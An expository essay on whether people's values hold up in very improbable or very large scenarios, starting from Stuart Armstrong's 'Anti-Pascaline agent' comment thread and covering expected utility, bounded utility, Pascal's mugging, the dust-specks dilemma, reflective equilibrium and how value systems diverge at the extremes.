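# Reflective disequilibrium about extreme cases: whether people's values hold up in very improbable or very large scenarios

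## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A person is in reflective disequilibrium when her judgements about particular cases still conflict with her general principles, so that further reflection would change some of them. Almost everyone has a few such conflicts. They cause the most trouble in extreme cases, which are far from ordinary experience in probability, size or kind. Examples are a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone, a population whose size is a fifty-digit number, and a way of life that no human has led. Whether people's values hold up in such cases is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

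Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, framed the question as a bet in 2015. He made this claim about people in the comments under his post *Anti-Pascaline agent*, which proposed a design for an artificial agent that disregards the best and worst outcomes when they are improbable enough. The post came out of a solo retreat, sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to think up ways of controlling artificial intelligence. His index of the results, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, dates the post to 12 March 2015.

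A commenter had objected to the whole approach because a utility function is supposed to record what its owner cares about. Such a function gives each outcome a number, and its owner prefers the option with the higher expected number. If she wants to tamper with the results, the commenter argued, either she distrusts the probabilities or the function never matched her values, in which case she should write a better one. Armstrong answered that there is wide latitude in extreme cases, because people's values are "generally solid for everyday events, and much more tentative in these cases". He bet that most people who fix their values for the extremes would find life in the worlds they describe very different from what they had expected, and would want to change those values if they could.

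The commenter found the idea of wanting to change one's values nonsensical and suggested instead that such people would find that their values differ from the simple model they had put forward earlier. The commenter thought even this point had little use, except as a warning against taking extreme and irreversible action based on a simple model that looks appealing. Armstrong replied that his design let people stay close to their simple model while reducing the risks of doing so.

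The exchange is a few paragraphs long and runs together four claims that need separate treatment:

1. People's values are solid for everyday cases.
2. Their values for extreme cases are tentative. The verdict is unsure, unstable, missing, or in conflict with their other verdicts.
3. Someone who fixed those values in advance, and then lived in the world they describe, would want to revise them.
4. People should therefore be wary of fixing their values by a simple model, a short explicit rule such as "maximise total happiness", and then acting on it, above all where nobody can undo the result.

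Armstrong offered no evidence for the first three, so "wager" is a fair word for what he offered. Any of the three could be true without the others. A person might be unsure what she thinks of a vast population and then, on joining one, find that her first guess suited her well. Another might be certain beforehand and turn out to be wrong. The advice to be wary also needs a premise that neither party stated, that the revised values would be a better guide than the original ones. Revised values aren't always better, as when a prisoner comes to love his jailer.

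### Expected utility, with and without a ceiling

Armstrong and his critic argued within a standard theory of choice, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a woman gives a quiet evening at home a utility of 10, a concert 30, and a wasted journey to a cancelled concert 0. If the concert has a 40% chance of going ahead, setting out has an expected utility of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = 12, so she should go. If the chance is only 30%, the expected utility of setting out is 9, so she should stay in.

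Those numbers describe only a person's preferences among gambles, not how much pleasure the outcomes bring. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived them from such preferences when they gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. Another commenter under Armstrong's post applied this to large numbers. Calling one outcome twice as good as another means only that the person would be equally happy with the lesser outcome for certain or with a 50% chance of the greater one and a 50% chance of nothing.

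The construction works only for preferences of a certain shape. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists the five conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences among gambles must satisfy if she is to count as maximising expected utility:

- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Completeness: she can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
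- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Reduction: a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is worth the same to her as the single gamble with the same overall odds.

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who violate them make patently bad choices over a series of decisions. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money.

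Completeness is the axiom hardest to reconcile with tentative values. It requires a verdict on every pair of options, including pairs nobody has ever thought about. If a person has no verdict on an extreme case, they have no utility there for a function to record. Armstrong took roughly this view later in the thread. He wrote that people do not have utilities but desires, preferences and moral sentiments, which they then try to translate into utilities, so his question was which utility function to choose. Much of the disagreement arose because his critic had assumed that the values were already there and that the function either matched them or failed to.

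A utility function is bounded if its values never exceed some finite limit, however good the outcome, and unbounded if they have no such limit. An ordinary moral principle leads to an unbounded function. Armstrong's example was the wish to treat the happiness of similar beings similarly. If each additional happy person counts for as much as the first, then a million of them are worth a million times as much as one, and utility grows without limit as the population grows.

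The commenter who had invoked von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that hardly anyone really values things like this, and proposed a test. A googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros. Is any reward so good that you would pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of getting it? If not, your utility function is bounded.

Let *c* be the utility a person loses by paying $100 and winning nothing, *p* the probability of winning, and *U* her net gain in utility if she wins, after the $100 payment. Buying the ticket is better than keeping the money when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which for tiny *p* means when *U* is greater than about *c*/*p*. If her utility has no upper limit, some reward is worth more than that, however small *p* is. So if she would refuse the ticket at those odds whatever the reward, her utility must have an upper limit,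 and no reward can be worth more to her than about *c*/*p*.

The commenter would refuse every such ticket, and believed that all real people would too, whatever they may say in theory. That belief is a guess about other people based on the commenter's own case. The argument also assumes that the person refusing maximises expected utility. If she refuses because she thinks expected utility is the wrong guide at such odds, her refusal doesn't show that her utility has a ceiling. The ceiling that the test does establish is enormous, about a googolplex times the value of $100, and Armstrong pointed out elsewhere in the thread that the familiar problems return when utilities are bounded but huge.

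His first critic raised a further difficulty with unbounded utility. Suppose a gamble offers a one-half chance of an outcome with utility 2, a one-quarter chance of an outcome with utility 4, a one-eighth chance of an outcome with utility 8, and so on forever. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. If utility is unbounded, there are outcomes good enough to make up such a gamble, and it is hard to be sure that any real course of action has zero chance of leading to them. The critic concluded that unbounded utility leaves the value of every realistic option undefined, and that people who describe their preferences this way have not yet worked out what they want.

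### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the best-known illustration of these difficulties in a blog post, *Pascal’s Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people far too large to write out in digits. The threat is absurd, but a sensible person does not give it a probability of exactly zero. The stranger can also make the number as large as he likes. Multiplying it by a million takes only a few more words, which do not obviously make the threat a million times less believable. If the stakes rise faster than the probability falls, their product must eventually outweigh five dollars, and then everything else a person might do with her life.

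The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an article in the journal *Analysis*. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. The mugger has no weapon, so he bargains. He and Pascal agree that the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which they call one util. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet. The offer has an expected value of 100 utils and Pascal would give up only 1, so his expected net gain is 99 utils, and he can find no mistake in the arithmetic. Every quantity is finite, so he can't fall back on objections to the original wager that depend on infinity.

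A bound on utility helps. If no outcome can be worth more than a million utils to Pascal, a promise to which he assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion has an expected value of at most one ten-billionth of a util, and he keeps his wallet. Another remedy is to hold that probabilities shrink faster than utilities grow. A participant in the thread under *Anti-Pascaline agent* favoured this approach, but added that both remedies are only rough guides until someone can calculate the bound or the rate of shrinkage. The mugger still gets the wallet if the bound is too high, and if it is too low, people must give up hopes that some of them cherish, such as the spread of humanity across the universe. The commenter with the googolplex test replied that a rule about probabilities misses the reason for refusing, since the refusal would stand even if the odds were one in a googolplex and everyone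 knew it.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, on the website gwern.net, separates a possible flaw in how the story's victim arrives at probabilities from the problem of what to do about improbable but enormous payoffs. Only the second concerns people's values, and it would remain even with a perfect theory of probability.

Armstrong's first critic thought the verdict that Pascal should keep his wallet was much less firm than it looks. In the real world, a person who wanted vast amounts of value would have better ways to seek it than paying muggers, and that may be why paying strikes people as silly. The critic then considered someone who is certain that no other opportunity in the whole future of the universe could yield as much as the mugger promises, but is slightly unsure about the mugger himself. The critic thought "yes, pay" was a plausible answer in that case, and found it strange that anyone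 could come to know so much about the universe. Armstrong answered that near certainty is reasonable enough if the promise is big enough. So two people who had both thought hard about the example disagreed about what it shows, and the critic could see the verdict change once the details were filled in. This is roughly what one would expect if values in extreme cases are tentative, though a single conversation is weak evidence.

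Yudkowsky's own position was also unsettled. In *Pascal's Mugging* he wrote that, by some internal criterion, he did not want the mugger's logic to govern his choices, and that he might have an answer if he could formalise that criterion. He had discussed a variant with friends in the summer of 2006, but still had no satisfying way to reconcile this verdict with expected utility, a principle he also held.

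### Reflective equilibrium and the demand for confidence

Moral philosophers have a standard procedure for dealing with a clash of this sort, called reflective equilibrium. John Rawls described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgements, the moral judgements she holds with confidence. Rawls wanted her to make them when she knows enough about the case, is free of fear and distress, and has nothing to gain or lose by the result. She then looks for general principles that fit and explain these judgements and extend to cases she has not yet considered.

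A person's principles and judgements never fit together perfectly at first. Suppose someone is drawn to the principle of maximising total happiness but is sure that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man, even to prevent a riot that would kill several people. She can amend the principle, perhaps by adding a rule against punishing the innocent. Or she can keep it and accept that the sheriff should frame the man, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Neither the principle nor the judgement automatically takes priority. Rawls treats even the firmest convictions, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is wrong, as only provisional fixed points. She reaches reflective equilibrium when these revisions bring her principles and judgements into agreement.

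Reflective equilibrium is narrow if a person has only found principles that match her initial judgements and smoothed out a few irregularities. It is wide if she has also weighed rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other sciences. Most philosophers who use the method aim for wide equilibrium, but Rawls doubted that anybody could ever fully reach it. If nobody does, the claim about extreme cases is interesting only if it means that people are much further from equilibrium about extreme cases, such as those involving a googolplex of lives, than about everyday ones, and that reflection would move them more.

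Rawls also excluded judgements that a person makes with hesitation or little confidence, and required any later revisions to carry conviction. T. M. Scanlon later defended a milder version as a practical compromise, since nobody can take account of every judgement she has ever made. If values in extreme cases are tentative, Rawls's condition removes most of them at the start. A person would then form a simple model of her values by basing her principles on everyday cases alone, finding them satisfactory, and extending them to vast populations and tiny probabilities without testing them there.

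Joseph Raz objected to the filter in 1982. He argued that if the purpose is to describe a person's moral capacity, it is self-defeating to discard some of its products beforehand. A judgement held with low confidence is likely to be rejected during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with the example of a man who has firm far-right commitments but also feels, faintly and without being able to explain it much, the appeal of equality and liberty. If only his confident judgements are admitted, the method will make his extremism more consistent, even though the hesitant ones might have found support in principles and changed his mind.

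Raz has the stronger position on extreme cases. Rawls would discard hesitant judgements, such as the uneasy sense that something has gone wrong when the mugger walks off with the wallet, but that unease may be the only sign that the principle has failed. Philosophers' own practice also supports Raz, since they routinely test principles on cases that few people can judge without some hesitation, such as machines that supply perfect experiences and creatures that turn resources into happiness more efficiently than any human being. We can admit hesitant judgements without giving them equal weight.

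Confidence is also an imperfect sign that a value has settled. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, a post that Armstrong's index lists under November 2017, conjectures that people's values are most changeable on issues they have thought about least, which would make their values about extreme cases very changeable. But the post also observes that a value someone holds more or less by accident can become very strong, and part of that person's identity, if others attack it. Someone who has spent ten years defending total happiness in arguments may feel no hesitation about a population of 10^50, and would pass Rawls's test without having learned anything about such a population.

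Reflective disequilibrium includes more than hesitation, because someone can be fully confident in beliefs that conflict. The thread under Armstrong's post gives an example. Someone believes that each further life saved counts for as much as the first, and that one ought to choose by expected utility. She is also sure that she would not pay $100 for one chance in a googolplex of saving people, however many would be saved. The first two beliefs imply that she ought to pay if the number of people is large enough, so she has to give up at least one of the three. She would never notice the conflict in everyday life, because nobody offers her such a gamble, and a charity that saves two lives for the same money as another saves one gives her no reason to doubt any of the three. Her beliefs can therefore be in equilibrium over every case she is likely to meet and still conflict over the googolplex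 gamble.

The method does not determine which belief she will give up, and people in her position make different choices. Armstrong wanted a design that respected the principle of counting similar beings alike up to the point where mugging becomes possible. His opponent with the googolplex test thought the principle itself was a mistake that came from a sound wish to be logical. He saw nothing unreasonable in caring more about benefits close at hand.

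In Armstrong's wager, people also change their minds because they have lived in a world, a cause of revision that Rawls barely mentions. In his procedure, reflective equilibrium, they change their minds because of arguments, principles and imagined cases. A philosopher could bring all her principles and judgements into agreement at her desk, and still find on moving into the world she had approved of that she had misjudged what it would be like. The "further reflection" in the definition of disequilibrium therefore has to include reflection by someone who has lived in the world being judged.

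## What makes a case extreme and what makes a value tentative

A case can be far from ordinary experience because its probability is tiny, because its numbers are huge, or because it involves a kind of being or way of life that nobody has encountered. Pascal's mugging combines a tiny probability with a huge number, so it is hard to tell which of them unsettles people. Other thought experiments separate the two better.

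### Tiny probabilities, huge numbers and unfamiliar kinds

The $100 bet at odds of one in a googolplex is extreme because its probability is so small. Small probabilities are common in daily life. Yudkowsky points out in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) that people who sneeze and do not call a doctor pass up some minute chance of saving a life. One in a googolplex is far smaller than that. If all eight billion people alive today had bought a ticket at those odds every second since the Big Bang, they would have bought fewer than 10^28 tickets, which would remove fewer than 28 of the googol zeros in the odds.

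The commenter who proposed the bet under *Anti-Pascaline agent* would refuse it even if he were certain of the odds. So suspicion of the seller, which might explain why someone refuses the mugger, can't explain his refusal.

The standard example involving huge numbers is a dilemma that Yudkowsky put to his readers in 2007. He asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years without hope or rest, or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye that they barely notice before blinking it away. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. A tower with only four layers is already a number with more than three trillion digits.

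*How bad is the torture option?*, a post on the same forum, assumes that a person has ten perceptions a second and that one such moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a dust speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the post mistakenly gives 1.5 billion, about a tenth of that). The torture is then as bad as about eight quadrillion specks, or roughly a million for every person now alive, which is far fewer than 3^^^3. Anyone who adds up pain in this way should choose the torture, even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of a trillion. One commenter doubted that his own horror of torture worked like this. He would rather have a false memory of five minutes of torture than of a year of it, so he thought he must be doing more than counting moments of pain.

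Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), uses large numbers differently, by varying how many people exist. If more total happiness is always better, then compared with ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. If an excellent life counts as 100 and a life barely worth living as 0.01, the ten billion excellent lives total one trillion, and slightly more than a hundred trillion lives barely worth living exceed that total. Parfit chose the name because he found the conclusion so hard to accept.

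Armstrong's example of an unfamiliar kind of case, in his 2019 post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, is a race of beings who are born slaves and want to be slaves. He describes the effect on our judgements as a web of connotations falling apart. "Slave" normally suggests captivity and a wish to escape, and neither is present here. We are still sure that we don't want to be slaves ourselves, but our objection to slavery in general becomes weaker, because much of what we objected to is absent.

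He also quotes a scene by the comic novelist Douglas Adams, in which an animal that wants to be eaten comes to the restaurant table and recommends its own liver. Arthur, one of the diners, thinks eating it would be heartless. His companion Zaphod answers that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

Armstrong finds the immediate choices in these cases fairly clear, because nobody gains if we free slaves who don't want freedom, or order an unwilling animal instead of a willing one. He is much less sure whether we should change the slaves' desires, and whether gentle manipulation would be any better than force. A commenter asked about a wizard who brainwashes an existing person into willing slavery, and thought most people would want to reverse the brainwashing. Armstrong replied that this victim, unlike a being created as a willing slave, had earlier wishes about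 his future, and that undoing the brainwashing would partly satisfy them. He would also prefer that nobody create such races, and proposed that we avoid such worlds by default.

The dust-specks case is extreme in scale but not strange, since everyone has had something in their eye and torture is familiar. Adams's scene is very strange, but it involves only one animal and one dinner, and the result of Arthur ordering the liver is certain. A one-in-a-googolplex chance of finding a lost umbrella is extreme only in its probability.

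An extreme case need not make anyone's values tentative, however. Nobody would hesitate over the umbrella, or over whether it is worse for 3^^^3 people to be tortured or for one person to get a speck in the eye. Extreme numbers and odds make a choice hard when they conflict with something else that people care about, such as sparing one person fifty years of agony.

A case about tiny probabilities can sometimes be turned into one about huge numbers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) does this in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, with an argument borrowed from the philosopher Michael Huemer. You can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe, or take one chance in Rayo's number, which is far larger than 3^^^3, of sparing one person torture. Sparing the toes seems clearly better. Now suppose there are Rayo's number of planets like Earth, far apart, and someone on each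 faces the same choice. If sparing the toes is better on every planet, whatever happens on the others, it is better on all of them together. Yet taking the small chance everywhere would prevent one torture on average, so a vast number of stubbed toes would be worse than about one torture. Someone who rejects this result, but is sure that sparing the toes is better on a single planet, has to say that the right choice on one planet depends on what people are choosing in distant galaxies.

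### What a person can live through

Armstrong's wager was about living in the worlds that extreme values describe. A person could, in principle, live in a very large or very strange world, but she can't experience a small probability this way. Suppose a woman buys the $100 ticket and wins. Her world is then the same as if her chance of winning had been one half. She can learn how good the prize is by living there, but not whether one chance in a googolplex of getting it was worth $100. If she loses, she learns even less, because almost everyone who buys a ticket will lose whether or not the bet is wise.

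In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky similarly separates the question of where to go from how to get there. A traveller can find out where a road leads by following it, and she may regret having gone. How to weigh probabilities is a question about getting there, and Yudkowsky thinks people's first impressions about such questions are much less trustworthy than their impressions about where to go.

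Living with the prize could still indirectly change how the winner values the bet. If she finds the prize only half as good as she expected, the same ticket is worth half as much to her, but the seller can make up for this by doubling the prize. Her experience would settle whether to take such bets only if it convinced her that no prize could be good enough, and living in one disappointing world gives her only weak evidence about better ones.

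Experience is also only a partial guide to huge numbers. A commenter under *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* observed that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate events, which nobody feels as a sum. Someone in the world of 3^^^3 specks would just blink once. Someone in Parfit's larger population would learn what a life barely worth living is like, and might find it better or worse than philosophers suppose, but she would not experience the other hundred trillion lives. The commenter concluded that the specks are together no worse than one speck. That doesn't follow, because nobody feels the total number of deaths in a war either, and a war that kills a million people is worse than one that kills a thousand.

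The wager applies best to unfamiliar ways of life. Someone could keep willing slaves for ten years and find that the arrangement had coarsened her, or that it troubled her less each year. So the third part of Armstrong's claim, about wanting to revise one's values after living by them, applies to outcomes, mostly strange ones. It doesn't directly address how much weight to give low probabilities, although he made the claim while arguing with his critic about that question.

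### Four ways for a value to be tentative

Armstrong called people's values in extreme cases "much more tentative" but did not define "tentative". The word could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| What "tentative" might mean | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| She has an answer but little confidence in it. | Ask how sure she is and what would change her mind. |
| Her answer varies with the wording or her mood. | Put the same case to her in different words, or again a month later. |
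| She has no answer. | Make one option slightly better. If she still can't choose, ask what could settle the question. |
| Her answers are firm but contradict each other. | Ask about related cases and principles, and check whether all her answers can be true together. |

Someone who says "I can't choose" may only mean that the options seem equally good. If so, making one option slightly better will settle the choice. If she still can't choose, she is either unsure which option is better or has no view at all. Someone who is unsure can usually describe an argument or a fact that would help her, while someone with no view doesn't know what to look for.

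The dust-specks case gives some evidence of low confidence. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports how readers of Less Wrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's dilemma became well known, answered the question. The specks were chosen by 435 people and the torture by 261, while 225 were not sure, 22 did not understand the question and 240 skipped it. About a quarter of those who gave any reply were unsure. Only 53 were unsure about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when someone has already predicted your choice, which suggests that an outlandish question does not always leave people unsure. But 297 were unsure about a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, and that puzzle does not depend on huge numbers. The respondents were also far from typical, since 89% were men, their average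 age was 28, and many had been reading about such puzzles for years. The survey did not ask those who chose an option how confident they were.

A single survey can't show whether people's answers vary, but rewording the dilemma can. Suppose 3^^^3 people must either each get a dust speck in the eye or all enter a lottery that picks one of them at random to be tortured for fifty years. Each person then faces either a certain speck or one chance in 3^^^3 of torture. People accept much larger risks of something terrible whenever they leave the house, so the lottery may seem the better choice. But it has the same result as choosing torture in the original dilemma, since one person is tortured and nobody gets a speck. Anyone who prefers the specks in the original version and the lottery in this one has an answer that depends on the wording.

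We could test whether someone has no answer by shortening the torture by a day. A person who thought the two options exactly equal should now choose the torture, so one who still can't choose did not think them equal. Some of Yudkowsky's first readers denied that there was an answer to find, and one compared the question to an inkblot, in which people see whatever is already in their own minds. The 240 people who skipped the question in the survey are no evidence for this view, because 240 also skipped Newcomb's problem. They may have been tired of a long questionnaire.

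The test for contradictions gives the clearest result. Bentham's Bulldog makes a spectrum argument that moves from torture to mild discomfort in tiny steps. It starts with one person in water at 200 degrees, which is torture. Putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees would be worse again. If these are degrees Fahrenheit, 9,500 such steps bring the water down to 105 degrees, slightly too hot for a comfortable bath. The number of people is then a 1 followed by 19,000 zeros, which is still far smaller than 3^^^3. If every step makes things worse, and if "worse" is transitive, all those uncomfortable baths together are worse than one person's torture.

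Someone may be certain that every step makes things worse, that "worse" is transitive, and that no number of mild discomforts is as bad as one torture, but these beliefs can't all be true. A commenter under the post would give up the claim about the steps, arguing that agony differs in kind from irritation, just as a gamma ray can displace an electron but a trillion radio waves can't. On this view, at some point on the scale, cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree must matter more than any increase in the number of people in it. Bentham's Bulldog finds such a jump unbelievable and concludes that the specks are worse. They disagree partly about whether anyone should trust a judgement about numbers this large.

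A value can pass some of these tests and fail others, depending on the person and the case. Yudkowsky's preference for the torture over the specks is solid, since it fits his principle that two independent harms are exactly twice as bad as one, and he shows little sign of doubting it. His values are tentative in the mugger case because he could not reconcile his refusal to be governed by the mugger's logic with expected utility.

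Armstrong was probably thinking more of missing answers than hesitant ones, since he thought that people have no utilities until they choose some. The spectrum argument creates more trouble for people who have answers. Someone who always answers "specks" without hesitation may not realize that her other beliefs rule that answer out.

### How solid everyday values are

Armstrong called values "generally solid for everyday events", but he can't reasonably have meant that everyone shares them, since people disagree bitterly about everyday matters such as abortion and eating meat. Solid values can also change. In the thread under *Anti-Pascaline agent*, one participant mentioned conversion to ethical veganism in reply to the commenter with the googolplex bet. The participant wrote that people sometimes discover that they care very much about something, or begin to care about it, and that nobody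 can rule this out by inspecting their own utility function. The commenter then described his refusal as his best estimate of how much he cared.

Everyday values contain contradictions too. Yudkowsky notes in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that people who insist no amount of money is worth a human life will drive an extra mile to save $10, and people who say the same about health buy the cheapest insurance. Many people who think it wrong to make animals suffer needlessly eat meat from factory farms.

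Armstrong's remark is more reasonable if it is read as a claim about one person at a time and most of the cases she meets. Her everyday values are solid if she usually has an answer, is confident of it, would give the same answer if asked next month in different words, and can see how her decisions turn out. On this reading, a committed vegetarian and a committed meat-eater can both have solid values about eating meat. Each may hold a few beliefs that conflict with one another, but these conflicts usually do limited damage. A man who drives an extra mile to save $10 runs a very slight risk and otherwise lives as before, whereas accepting the mugger's arithmetic could require him to give up everything else he cares about.

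On this reading, the first part of Armstrong's claim is plausible for keeping promises, returning borrowed money and helping a neighbour who has fallen. It is less plausible for abortion, at least among people who feel torn about it. Their difficulty may resemble the one about willing slaves. A fetus has some of the features that normally go together in a person but lacks others, so words such as "person" and "killing" lose some of their usual connotations. If that is right, a value can be tentative even in a case as familiar as pregnancy, because people's ordinary concepts do not quite fit it.

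## Why values that agree on everyday cases diverge on extreme ones

A woman can have firm and sensible views about every case she has faced and still have no settled view about a choice that affects a trillion lives. One explanation is that many different sets of values lead to the same everyday choices. Neither she nor anyone else can then tell from her past choices which set is hers, because the sets lead to different choices only in cases unlike any she has faced.

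### Two people who agree up to a million lives

Suppose Anna and Ben both want to save lives. Anna counts each life equally, however many others she has saved, so for her the value of saving *n* lives is u(n) = n. Ben's values have a ceiling, *B*, which we can set at a billion:

v(n) = B(1 − e^(−n/B)), with B = 10^9

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. When *n* is much smaller than *B*, Ben's value is lower than Anna's by a fraction of about n/(2B). At a million lives, Anna's value is 1,000,000 and Ben's is about 999,500, a difference of 0.05%. At 10^12 lives, Anna's value is a trillion, but Ben's has reached its ceiling of a billion, a thousandth of hers.

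Suppose Anna and Ben must each choose between saving 100,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^12. Anna values the gamble at 1,000,000, ten times as much as the certain rescue, so she gambles. Ben values the gamble at only 1,000 and the certain rescue at 99,995, so he declines the gamble.

In theory, someone could have predicted this from their earlier choices. Suppose Anna and Ben can each either save 500,000 people for certain or take a chance of saving a million. Anna would gamble if the chance were above 50%, and Ben would if it were above 50.0125%. They would choose differently only if the chance fell between those figures, and nobody knows the chances of a real rescue that precisely. When the choice is between saving one life for certain and a chance of saving two, the gap between their thresholds is 500,000 times narrower.

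Ben may not know where his own ceiling is. Everyday choices rule out very low ceilings. If his ceiling were 100, he would think saving 1,000 people only about 5% better than saving 300, and hardly anyone thinks that. But the same choices can't rule out high ceilings, and how high his ceiling is matters for the gamble.

| Ceiling | Shortfall from Anna's value at a million lives | Value of 100,000 lives for certain | Value of the gamble | Choice |
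|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.05% | 99,995 | 1,000 | Certain rescue |
| 10^11 | 0.0005% | just under 100,000 | 99,995 | Certain rescue, by a hair |
| 10^12 | 0.00005% | just under 100,000 | 632,121 | Gamble |
| None (Anna) | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Gamble |

Anna and Ben can disagree even when far fewer than a trillion lives are at stake. About eight billion people are alive today, and with a ceiling of a billion, Ben would think saving all of them is less than 2% better than saving half of them. This is one drawback of a ceiling, and it could lead him and Anna to disagree about how much to spend on preventing a nuclear war.

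### Why the best at one thing is seldom the best at another

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argued that whole moral systems can similarly agree on everyday cases and diverge on extreme ones. He started from a statistical pattern that Gregory Lewis (2014) described in *Why the tails come apart*. The "tails" are the far ends of a distribution, such as the tallest people or the fastest tennis servers. Height helps in basketball, but thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and do not play professionally. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

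Perhaps too much of a good thing does harm, as when a very tall player loses agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Measure two quantities in standard deviations above or below their averages, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Let *r* be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. If both follow the usual bell curve and are jointly normal, then someone who scores *x* on the first quantity has an expected score on the second of

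expected y = r × x

With a correlation of 0.5, a person four standard deviations above average on one measure, which is about one person in 32,000, can be expected to be only two above average on the other, a level that about one person in 44 exceeds. The gap between the two scores grows in proportion to *x*. (Lewis describes 0.5 as the "R-square", the share of the variation that one measure explains, but his calculation uses the correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation.)

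He illustrates the cause with an imaginary society in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3 above. Their combined scores are about 5.5 and 6, so the richest person is likely to come from the larger group, even though extra intelligence always helps.

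For two candidates, the essayist Gwern gives the exact probability that the same person comes top on both measures as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the measures and the angle is in radians. With a correlation of 0.92, this is about 87%. In his simulations, the chance falls to about 50% at the same correlation when there are about 190 candidates. He also cites a 1960 proof by the statistician Sibuya that the link between the two top scores disappears as the number of candidates grows, so the chance of a shared winner falls towards zero unless the correlation is perfect.

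Even so, the first measure is useful for predicting the second. Gwern points out that the top scorer on one is likely to be well above average on the other, and Lewis would bet that a man who is 6 feet 11 inches tall is better at basketball than one who is 6 feet 4, if he knew nothing else about them.

A commenter under Lewis's essay added that the correlation can reverse among people chosen for a high combined score, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Math and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, go together in the population as a whole, but among students at a university that admits people with roughly the same total, those with higher math scores tend to have lower verbal scores. Similarly, when people compare only futures that already look excellent, the ones with more of one good thing may tend to have less of another, even if the two usually go together.

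### From happiness to moral systems

Alexander first applied the pattern to happiness. Scandinavians come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin Americans come out happiest when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel. Australians do well on freedom from depression, and people in some African countries do well on how meaningful they find their lives. Alexander doesn't conclude that "happiness" is an empty word, since everyone would agree that a millionaire who hikes and plays with his children is happier than a prisoner in constant pain.

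In his account, a child learns the word from clear cases like these, in which all the ingredients of happiness are present or all are missing, so she doesn't learn how much each ingredient counts. She will still have an opinion about whether a Finn who is satisfied with his life but seldom cheerful is happier than a Costa Rican who is often cheerful but dissatisfied. Alexander suspects that her opinion depends on accidents in how she learned the word. Another child who saw the same examples could form the opposite opinion, and the two might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness without noticing that they meant slightly different things by it.

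He thinks people learn morality in the same way, from cases such as stealing from the poor and giving to charity, on which nearly every moral system agrees, and that the systems diverge when someone takes them to extremes. In his deliberately comic examples, maximising pleasure ends with a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious devotion ends with people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. He compares the systems to the lines of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network. A passenger could take any train between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but beyond West Oakland one line went to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

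The rail map fits morality better than the statistical analogy does. If moral systems were related the way height and basketball skill are, the best possible world according to one would still be quite good according to the others. But a religious believer would think the universe of drugged rats an abomination. Alexander noticed this difficulty and admitted that he did not know how to describe the pattern mathematically.

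One reason is that nobody designed the population of basketball players to separate height from skill, whereas someone trying to maximise pleasure and ignoring everything else would build the universe of rats. Choosing the option that one measure rates best makes any flaw in the measure matter more. The other reason is that values can fit the same cases and then extend differently, as Anna's and Ben's did. A small initial difference can become a large one. Two straight railway lines that leave a station two degrees apart are about 35 metres apart after one kilometre and 35 kilometres apart after a thousand.

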